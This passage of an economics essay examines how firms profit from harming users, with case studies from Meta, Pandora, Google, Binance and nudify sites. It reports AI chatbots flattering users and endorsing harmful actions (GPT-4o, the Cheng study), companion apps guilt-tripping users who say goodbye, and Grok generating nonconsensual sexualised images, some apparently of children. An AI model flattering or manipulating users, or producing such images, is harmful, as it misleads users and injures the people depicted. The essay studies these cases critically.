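Meta will pay the settlement over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. Ten equal payments of $1.22 billion, discounted at 4 percent a year, are worth about $9.9 billion today. Meta recorded a charge of $9.89 billion, though it may have calculated that figure differently. The minimum settlement equals about 22 days of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The states began investigating in 2021 and sued in 2023.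 The settlement still needed court approval when they announced it.

Penalties can be larger still. EconoTimes' *Meta Records $9.89 Billion Legal Charge Tied to Teen Social Media Agreement* (2026) reports that by October 2026, a New Mexico court had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case. Both amounts are far above the $1 billion in penalties that Meta's staff expected for scam ads.

A $12.2 billion penalty would make tolerating scams unprofitable only if Meta would have lost less than that by removing them. At the 2024 rate, the higher-risk ads would bring in $35 billion over five years. If honest advertisers replaced most of that revenue, as in the auction example, Meta would gain only about $6 billion by leaving the scams in place, half the penalty. But if removing them cost as much as Meta feared verification would, up to $7.9 billion a year, Meta would gain more than $39 billion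 by leaving them in place, over three times the penalty.

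## Products that trade users' welfare for engagement

Engagement is how often and how long people use a product. Most online services try to increase it because they earn money from ads or need subscribers to renew. A service can raise engagement by becoming more useful, but also by flattering its users or making it awkward for them to leave. It can also trade some engagement for money by showing existing users more ads. Scam ads take a lot of money from a few people, whereas flattery, awkward exits and extra ads harm most users only a little at a time. Users may therefore take a long time to react, and may not react at all if they enjoy the change.

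### Pandora's 21-month test of extra ads

Pandora, an American internet radio service, played free music with ads and sold an ad-free version for $4.99 a month. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on almost 35 million of its listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned 1 percent of listeners to each of nine groups, and another 10 percent to a control group that kept the usual ads. The nine groups had three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Listeners stayed in the same group throughout.

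The number of ads each group heard differed less than planned because Pandora did not always have a suitable ad to play and the experiment covered only its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80 percent of listening. The groups ranged from 2.7 ads an hour to 5.0.

Each extra ad per hour eventually reduced listening by 2.1 percent. Listeners mostly kept their sessions about as long as before, but opened the app on fewer days or stopped using it. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months, then levelled off. A 1 percent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02 percent at first and by 0.07 percent at the end. A one-month test would therefore have found only about a third of the damage.

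Whether that error leads to a bad decision depends on how much the change earns. The control group heard about 3.6 ads an hour, so adding one more per hour would be a 28 percent increase. The table compares that addition with a hypothetical change that annoys listeners just as much but raises income per hour of listening by only 1 percent. The table assumes that advertisers keep paying the same price per ad and ignores subscriptions.

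| | Income per hour of listening | Total ad income in a one-month test | Total ad income in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more ad per hour | +28% | +27% | +25% |
| Equally annoying change that earns less | +1% | +0.4% | −1.1% |

Based on the one-month test, Pandora would adopt both changes, and the second would lose money. But the extra ad would still be profitable after 21 months. Listeners did punish Pandora for a worse product, though not enough to make leaving out the ad more profitable.

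Extra ads also pushed some people to subscribe, but more than twice as many stopped listening. Each additional ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a subscription at the end of the study by about 0.14 percentage points and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points. WIRED's *Pandora Learns the Cost of Ads, and of Subscriptions*, which covered the 2018 version of the study, reported that three people left for each one who subscribed, and that the new subscriptions did not make up for the ad revenue lost from people who left or listened less. That comparison leaves out the extra ads that the remaining listeners heard.

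Pandora later ran a second experiment on more than seven million users. According to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, listening took more than a year to settle at its new level, but subscriptions took less than six months. A company that looked at its results after six months would see nearly all of the new subscriptions and only part of the lost listening.

### What Pandora did next

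In early 2017 Pandora's president, Mike Herring, expressed "a willingness to be more aggressive with ad load" (RAIN News' *Pandora earnings* (2017)). By the second quarter, Pandora averaged 5.3 ads an hour, up from 3.3 a year earlier, according to the script of its *Q217 Financial Results Conference Call* (2017). That was slightly more than the group given the most ads in the experiment had heard. There is no evidence that the experiment prompted the increase, and the researchers' agreement with Pandora prevented them from discussing what the results meant for company policy.

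Advertising revenue rose by 5 percent over that year and revenue per hour of listening rose by 24 percent, so listening with ads fell by about 15 percent. Judging by the experiment, two extra ads an hour would eventually reduce listening by only about 4 percent, so most of the decline must have had other causes. Some listeners had bought subscriptions. Pandora had also limited listening hours earlier in the year, and it lost users after filling too many ad slots with promotions for its own paid service (AdExchanger's *Pandora Doubles Down On Ads To Make 2017 Its Big Comeback Year* (2017)).

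Pandora's active users fell by 2.7 percent to 76 million, and Naveen Chopra, then its interim chief executive, acknowledged that an increase in ads was part of the reason. By 2018, Spotify had 71 million paying subscribers and Pandora had 5.5 million. But Spotify had long let people choose individual songs, which Pandora began to offer widely only in 2017, so Spotify's success is weak evidence that listeners rewarded a rival for playing fewer ads.

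### How Google measured the damage from bad ads

People who click on disappointing search ads gradually learn to ignore ads in general, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. It is hard to detect in an ordinary A/B test, which compares how two random groups respond to different versions of a product. A group that sees more ads has more to click on, and this immediate effect can hide a much smaller change in people's willingness to click.

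Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how they separated the two:

1. Google showed one group of users a changed set of ads, usually for about three months, while a comparison group saw the normal ones.
2. It then showed both groups the same ads.
3. It compared how often they clicked. Since both groups now saw the same ads, any difference had to come from what they had experienced earlier.

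This method gives no result until the treatment ends. To track users' learning as it happened, Google also showed the changed ads to a new random sample of users each day. These users had seen normal ads until then, so Google could compare them with the long-exposed group to measure how far that group's habits had shifted. In ten such experiments, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen, measured by the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to (Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*).

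Google took the opposite approach from Pandora. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

The difference is probably due to how the two companies were paid. Search advertisers usually pay for clicks, so Google loses income when people ignore ads, even if they search as much as before. Pandora's advertisers paid for the ads Pandora played, so it lost income only when people listened less. A bad search ad also reduces clicks on other advertisers' ads, which costs Google money because it sells all of them.

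Google had less reason to protect the quality of its ordinary search results. In a US antitrust case, the court noted an internal study that found Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. The court took this as a sign of monopoly power. Long experiments can show a company that users react to lower quality more strongly than it expected, but they give it no reason to maintain quality if users have nowhere else to go.

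### GPT-4o's five days of flattery

Chatbot makers can collect users' opinions within seconds through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these ratings a bigger role in training an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model praised users excessively, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

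OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the problem arose. During one stage of training, the company scores the model's answers on several measures, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. The update added users' ratings to those measures. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main measure's influence, which had limited flattery.

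Suppose, for example, a candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the original measures and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user approval counts for 20 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the answers and users' tastes haven't changed.

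OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, and its safety tests focused on deliberate misuse. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable evaluations and A/B test.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattery therefore lasted about five days, while 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

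That is a very short time compared with Demand Media's five years, partly because the flattery was extreme enough for people to notice and complain about. OpenAI could also reverse the change easily, because it had kept the old version and could replace the model for everybody at once. A milder form of flattery that raised ratings without attracting ridicule would have passed the same tests and might have stayed in the product.

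### Why people rate flattery as good advice

Milder flattery was already common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47 percent more often than human advisers did.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models still sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. They also endorsed 47 percent of statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone or acting irresponsibly.

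Reddit voters can be wrong, and their verdicts probably reflect American norms. The rates for general advice and harmful actions also cover only answers that clearly took a side, which were less than a third of a typical model's answers. Counting neutral answers would lower these rates, although Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns when they included implied approval.

They then tested how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either supported them or agreed with the human verdict against them. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a candid chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were with the flattering version.

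| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering version more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects were similar across age groups, personalities and attitudes to AI, so they were not limited to especially vulnerable people.

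The smaller effects in the live chats are the better guide to ordinary use, since participants knew their own conflicts and could argue back. The experiments measured what people intended immediately afterwards, not whether they later apologised or kept using the flattering chatbot for months. Part of the difference may also come from the candid version, because people dislike being told they are wrong and may think less of whoever says it. But chatbot companies face the same problem when they decide how candid to make their products.

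Some of the harm falls on people outside the conversation, such as someone who never receives an apology because a chatbot advised against it. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and some of them pressure users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes across six apps. In five of the apps, the chatbot answered more than a third of goodbyes, on average, with a manipulative message. For example, it might make the user feel guilty or hint at something they would miss by leaving. The sixth app, which was designed for wellbeing, never did this.

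In experiments with American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the increase. The messages also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling.

A company that tracked only the length of conversations would count this as a success, just as Pandora would have been too optimistic if it had judged its listeners' reaction after a month. Most people write very little after saying goodbye, so 14 times as much may still be only a few minutes. To gain those minutes, the company risks losing the customer's future payments. But the experiments recorded what people said they would do, and Pandora's listeners took more than a year to finish reacting.

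Reputation might restrain apps that guilt-trip users, because users can recognise the tactic and resent it. It is much less likely to restrain apps that flatter users, because the people whom flattery harms rate it more highly.

### When a platform knows what users will like too much

In Klein and Leffler's account, reputation works because a bad product soon disappoints the buyer. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a platform can predict which bad products will take longest to disappoint buyers.

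In their model, a platform offers a user one of several products at a time. Each product is either good or bad, and the user can learn which only by using it. Good products never produce bad news. Bad products produce it at an average rate of γ, unless they are "glossy", meaning that something such as an attractive appearance or a delayed cost hides their faults. The gloss wears off at rate ρ. Somebody who keeps using a glossy product therefore discovers that it is bad after an average of

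1/ρ + 1/γ

If a product's initial appeal lasts one month on average and bad news then takes another month to arrive, the user learns of the problem after two months. If the appeal lasts two years, the user learns of it after 25 months, which is long enough for the phone-charger shop to profit from cheating.

Users in the model know that some bad products are glossy. Their only mistake is not realising that the platform can use data on how similar people behaved to tell which ones. They therefore do not treat a recommendation from the platform as a warning.

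The platform can use its knowledge to help or harm users. Suppose that half of all products are good and that half of the bad ones are glossy. Good products are never glossy in the model, so a product without gloss has a two-in-three chance of being good, compared with one in two for a random product. A platform therefore helps users by steering them away from glossy products. But a glossy product is a safe source of income for the platform, because it will not produce bad news for a while.

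Acemoglu and colleagues prove that whether the platform's knowledge helps or harms users depends on how long the gloss lasts. If the gloss fades quickly (ρ is large), the platform gains little from glossy products, and users are better off. If it fades slowly (ρ is small), the platform raises its profits by recommending glossy products ahead of better ones, and users are worse off than if it had known nothing.

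When gloss lasts a long time, a wider choice of products makes this worse. If a quarter of all products are glossy, as above, the chance that a platform has at least one glossy product rises from 25 percent with one product to 94 percent with ten. Something similar may happen when a chatbot company tries many versions of a model and keeps the one users like best after a few days. The more versions it tries, the more likely it is to find one that people like for the wrong reasons.

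Flattery may be even harder to detect than the model suggests. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice not to apologise may lose a friend months later and blame the friend. In the model's terms, γ is small as well as ρ, so bad news remains rare even after users stop enjoying the compliments.

The model has only one platform, which leaves open whether a rival could attract users by being more honest. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest this would be difficult at first, because people who compared the two chatbots would tend to prefer the flattering one. An honest rival would need customers who judge advice by its results, such as businesses that lose money when an AI model approves a bad plan.

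### What has limited flattery and manipulation

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update voluntarily and changed how it approves new models. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release, treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The last change would help with products that gradually annoy users, as Pandora's ads did. It would help less with flattery that users keep enjoying, because their long-term satisfaction would also be high.

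Replacing a flattering model can lose a company goodwill. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent on a test designed to provoke them. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmth and demanded the model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some of these users may have valued the old model's style or their familiarity with it more than its flattery, but a company watching would have learned that reducing flattery is commercially risky.

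Subscriptions weaken a company's incentive to prolong conversations more than its incentive to tell users what they want to hear. A customer who pays a flat monthly fee brings in no more money by chatting for an extra hour, and the company has to pay for the extra computing. A company that relies on ads has more reason to prolong conversations. But both kinds of company want people to come back, and participants in the Cheng study said they were more likely to return to the flattering chatbot.

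Lawsuits have had more effect on companion apps, though slowly. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into a harmful emotional dependence. The company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, 13 months after the lawsuit and more than three years after its service opened to the public. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle this case and several similar ones. Meta's much larger settlement over minors on Instagram took even longer. Courts respond most readily when there is an identifiable victim and a severe injury, and someone who became slightly more self-righteous after a year of flattering advice would struggle to prove any damage.

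It is unclear whether chatbots in general have become less flattering. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The 2025 version of the study reported about 50 percent, but both figures come from the same research project, so comparing them cannot show a trend. OpenAI did compare GPT-5 with an older model, but the company designed the test itself and used prompts meant to elicit flattery. It would be more convincing to put the Cheng study's questions to each new model on release, and to follow users for at least a year, as Pandora did, to see whether those who received candid advice came to prefer it.

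## Grok's image editing and the "nudify" apps

"Nudify" tools use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Flattering chatbots mostly harm their users, but these tools give users what they want and harm the person in the photograph, usually a woman who has never dealt with the seller. Customer dissatisfaction therefore will not end the period in which they can outcompete more careful products. Small, often anonymous websites have sold such images for years. Around the turn of 2026, Grok, the chatbot of a well-known AI company, produced millions of sexualised images.

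### Two weeks on X

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. It gained picture-editing tools in late December 2025, according to *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026). Grok has a public account on X, so anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and ask for changes. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly.

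Requests soared on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The number of images Grok's account posted rose 14-fold, from 311,762 in the previous nine days to more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked some by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) classified a random sample and scaled up the result. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* looked for people in minimal clothing.

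| | Images examined | Period | Share sexualised | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% | – |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | at least 41% (women only) | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% | 3.0 million |

Definitions explain much of the difference between the totals. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and included swimwear. Musk has sued CCDH over earlier research, but Bouchaud's separate sample also put the share above half. None of the totals is a count of victims, since some people, like Musk, asked for pictures of themselves. Even the lowest total is very large compared with the 43,000 fake sexual videos that one of the biggest forums for them held at its peak in 2023.

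CCDH's sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which gives

101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Sampling error alone puts the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes in judging age could widen that range considerably.

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Six days later, it said the account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user. People could make these images on X's public pages for about two weeks, and for the last six days this was in effect a paid feature.

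X acted fastest on images that outsiders could see and count. The January limits on real people did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users generate images in private. In February, reporters found that the chatbot still made such images when asked, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok's platform in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

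### Investigations and lawsuits

Countries including France, Britain, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were investigating Grok by early January (TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour*). French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, Lawfare reported. That month SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI. SpaceX later warned investors that the inquiries could cause it to lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past" (The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt*, 2026). The company reserved more than $500 million for potential litigation losses (OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content*, 2026).

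On 23 November, almost 11 months after Musk's bikini picture, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and related companies. Oregon's complaint relies on a consumer-protection law and alleges that the companies misled users about Grok's safeguards (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Oregon is using a law about deceived customers to address harm that fell largely on other people.

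The complaint also alleges that Grok lacked precautions it calls industry standard, such as adequate testing for misuse before release, filters on requests and results, and outside evaluations. It says the company promoted a "Spicy" mode to stand out from competitors. The company replied that offenders had deliberately worked around its safeguards and that it had promptly tightened them.

Oregon cites a rise in the companies' own reports of suspected child exploitation, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The increase fits the allegation, but a company that started searching more thoroughly would also file more reports.

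### What the episode cost the company

Grok did not immediately lose users. Its share of Americans who use a chatbot app on a given day rose from 12 percent in December to 15.2 percent in January (Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026)). Reuters reported a rise from 14 to 17.8 percent, but its January figures for Grok, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini add up to 100 percent, so Reuters' figures appear to be the same data with all other chatbots left out.

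The share had been 1.6 percent in January 2025, according to Kantrowitz (2026), so it had grown by about one percentage point a month before the episode. The gain in January 2026 was roughly two points above that trend. Some of the extra users may have come to undress people in photos, and others may have heard of Grok through the news. An analyst quoted by Reuters thought promotion on X was the main reason for Grok's growth. Monthly users also rose that January, from about 47 million to 60 million, but they had already risen in each of the previous three months (Aigazine's *Grok AI sees 29% user surge and 43% download jump*).

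Downloads then fell from a peak of more than 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April, according to figures cited by Social Media Today. People who wanted sexualised images may have lost interest after the restrictions, but charging for some functions would also put off people who wanted ordinary pictures.

Oregon's complaint implies that Grok's rivals had the safeguards it lacked. If so, having them did not determine which companies gained customers. In the year to January 2026, Gemini's share rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent, while ChatGPT's fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent.

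The effect on revenue is just as hard to isolate. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that subscription revenue from Grok and X rose by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the 6.3 million subscribers were paying for X. Advertising sales fell by $100 million, which SpaceX blamed on an overhaul of its advertising tools, but a boycott over the images would also have appeared in the accounts as lower ad sales.

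Even if the episode had caused the entire rise in subscription revenue, matching the $500 million reserve would take almost three such quarters. The reserve may cover unrelated cases, and some new subscribers will keep paying, so this is only a rough indication that the episode lost money.

The company's value and later revenue are even weaker evidence of the scandal's commercial effect. SpaceX's purchase valued xAI at $250 billion within weeks of the scandal, but Musk ran both companies, so the price was not an independent judgement. SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, helped by computing leases and the acquisition of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools (Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Anthropic alone has agreed to pay $15 billion a year to use SpaceX's data centres. At the full rate, that would be $3.75 billion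 a quarter, about half of the third-quarter total. It is unclear whether the company lost any government contracts because of the scandal.

### The trade in nudify websites

The first nudify app appeared around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* identified 181 websites that let users create sexualised images from photographs of real people. Together they had about 40 million unique visitors a month. If one visitor in ten made a single image, the sites would produce four million a month, more than CCDH's estimate of the sexualised images on X. Researchers could not count these images the way they counted Grok's, because the sites do not publish them.

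The trade's growth rate is uncertain. Ten leading sites had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4 percent in six months (Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*). The ten most-visited sites had 38 million a year later, but the two lists may not cover the same sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's top ten averaged 54 million visits a month that winter, but its broad definition included face-swapping and general image-editing tools.

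Sites typically give away one to five images, then sell credits or a subscription for $10 to $20 a month. If one in a thousand of the 40 million visitors spends $10 in a month, the trade takes in about $5 million a year, or $48 million if one in a hundred does. Running costs are probably modest, because many of these tools are built on image models that anyone can download for free.

Nudify sites depend on mainstream companies. In 2025, Lakatos examined 85 of them for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62, and visitors could sign in to 53 with a Google account. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms that year.

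Removing the advertising would probably not be enough. More than half of the visits to the top ten nudify sites listed by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue came from people who went straight to the site, and another quarter from search engines. Display ads and social media together accounted for about 6 percent, although some regular visitors presumably first found a site through an ad.

Payments are also harder to cut off than they were for spam pharmacies, which needed accounts that could take Visa or Mastercard. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 sites closely and found card payments passing through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the seller. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. One large site took 12 cryptocurrencies and recruited people to collect payments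 through their personal accounts, advertising that they could earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

The women in the photographs also have no organisation like the brand owners who pursued the pharmacies' banks, and many will never learn which site made the pictures of them.

Operators can also change names. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) investigated Clothoff and three similar services and found that they had near-identical designs and that the same company names appeared on different services over time. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority banned Clothoff from processing Italians' personal data (MLex, *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data*, 2025), but the ban did not remove the service elsewhere.

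Researchers have measured how well the trade as a whole survives removals, but not how many days a particular site takes to return. Returning is cheap, since one customer's monthly subscription pays for a new web address. Losing visitors who knew the old address harms a site more than that expense.

App stores have had more success against nudify apps, which were easy to find in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026 but no longer appeared in the same searches in June. Grok stayed in both stores throughout the January scandal and climbed their rankings, while critics pointed out that Apple and Google had removed other apps for less serious violations (Molla, in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings*).

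### The EU ban

The European Union's ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about seven years after the first nudify app and 11 months after the surge on X. It was part of a package of changes to the EU's AI Act that the European Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025, before the Grok scandal (ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*). Lawmakers and governments agreed on the ban in May, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) called global outrage over Grok. The ban seems to have resulted more from two weeks of public images from a famous company than from years of private images from obscure websites.

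The EU ban covers AI systems sold for making sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. It also covers general-purpose systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026), so it can apply to a chatbot like Grok as well as to a specialist site.

Targeting the tools has an advantage over removing images one at a time, because many images can be visible before they are removed. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that American and British rules require platforms to take such images down within 48 hours. CCDH's estimate implies that Grok posted about 190 sexualised images a minute. If each had stayed up for 48 hours, roughly 550,000 would have been visible at any time.

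*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. The sites mainly asked users to confirm that they had consent. When Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who did not exist, none rejected it because of its content. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have shut down.

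One day is too short to judge how well authorities will enforce the ban. Only about a sixth of visits to the top ten sites came from the EU in October, so even perfect enforcement there would leave them most of their audience. Banning a website also leaves the underlying AI model available. The Next Web describes an audit of tools on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The audit found that only 3 percent of those tools moderated their own output.

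### A named company and anonymous operators

| | Grok's account on X | Nudify websites |
|---|---|---|
| Began | late December 2025 | about 2019 |
| Position in early December 2026 | restricted since January, two state lawsuits pending | nine of the ten largest still online in the EU |
| What authorities can reach | offices, revenue, app-store listings | often little more than a web address |

Fines under the EU ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Seven percent of SpaceX's AI revenue for one quarter would be $532 million. A higher maximum would make little difference to an operator nobody can identify, who may never pay anything.

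X's size made the harm worse because hundreds of millions of people could use the tool and strangers saw the results. It also gave governments a company to investigate and sue, but X kept its users during the investigations and lawsuits.

For the websites, the nearest equivalents are the companies that supply them. Shultz and colleagues recommend requiring app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. The Commission has moved in that direction by formally asking Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudify tools. A site can change its web address in minutes, but it would struggle to replace Google's search results or Apple's app store.

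## Binance, Wish and the record of corporate misconduct

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance and the shopping app Wish both grew quickly while neglecting duties that more careful companies observed. Binance was still the world's largest exchange in June 2026, two and a half years after it pleaded guilty to federal crimes. Wish, unlike X, lost almost everything once customers turned away, and its owner sold the app in 2024 for about 1 percent of what the company had been worth when it went public. Two cases aren't enough to tell us what usually happens, but economists have studied hundreds of other companies that broke the law.

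### Binance's growth and guilty plea

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened in 2017. It matches people who want to buy coins such as Bitcoin with people who want to sell them, and charges a small fee on each trade. US law requires exchanges that serve Americans to register, identify their customers, report suspicious transactions and refuse business that breaks sanctions. These checks cost money and turn some customers away, so an exchange that skips them can grow faster.

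On 21 November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to failing to register, failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, and violating sanctions law. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and resigned as chief executive, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). Binance had "prioritized growth, market share, and profits over compliance with U.S. law", according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Changpeng Zhao*. InvestmentNews' *Binance to pay $4.3B in settlement as firm, CEO plead guilty* cites a court filing that recorded at least 1.1 million transactions between customers in the United States and Iran, worth more than $898 million. The attorney general, Merrick Garland, said that Binance had become the largest exchange "in part because of the crimes it committed". This is a prosecutor's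 view, and it doesn't establish how much the crimes contributed to Binance's growth.

Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion, including a $1.8 billion fine and $2.5 billion in disgorgement, which means handing over the proceeds of an offence (A&O Shearman's *Historic Penalties For Cryptocurrency Exchange's AML-Related Violations* (2023)). In 2025, its customers made $7.25 trillion of spot trades, in which people buy the coins themselves (BitPinas' *Binance Retains "King of Crypto" Title in 2025*). At that volume, Binance could recover the $4.3 billion in a year, before costs, with a fee of six cents on every $100. But WuBlockchain, which compiled the trading figures, warns in its *2025 CEX Annual Report* that some of the volume may be wash trading, where traders buy from themselves to make a market look busy.

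The table shows how Binance's market share has changed. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of a coin. The February and earlier figures come from Bloomberg Law's *Binance's Grip on Crypto Loosens as Market Crash Rattles Faith* (2026), and the June figures from CoinMarketCap's *CMC Monthly Exchange Report June* (2026).

| Binance's share of | Earlier | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
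| Bitcoin spot trading | 77% (peak) | 27% (February) |
| Trading in all tokens | 52% | 32% (February) |
| Derivatives trading | 76% (peak) | 40% (June) |
| Spot and derivatives together | – | 39.5% (June) |

CoinMarketCap put Binance's share of spot trading in June at 35 percent. Binance owns CoinMarketCap, but this figure is close to the independent February figure for all tokens.

Binance lost market share, but the guilty plea may not be the main reason. Its peak is a poor baseline because its dominance had grown after FTX, a large rival, collapsed in 2022. Its spot volume fell by only 0.5 percent between 2024 and 2025, so customers were not deserting it in the second year after the plea. Bloomberg Law links the later decline to a market crash that shook traders' faith. That decline partly reversed. Binance's share of derivatives trading among the ten largest exchanges rose from 33.2 percent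 in January 2026 to 35.7 percent in March (CoinGlass' *2026 Q1 Cryptocurrency Market Share Research Report* (2026)), and in April it gained more market share than any other exchange (CoinDesk Data's *Exchange Review April 2026* (2026)).

The business that Binance lost did not clearly go to careful rivals. OKX, which ranked second in June 2026 with 16.6 percent of all trading, had pleaded guilty in 2025 to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business in the United States. Coinbase, a listed American exchange, had 1.6 percent. The comparison is rough, because derivatives made up 84.5 percent of the total and exchanges differ in how many derivatives they sell.

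### Wish's rise and sale

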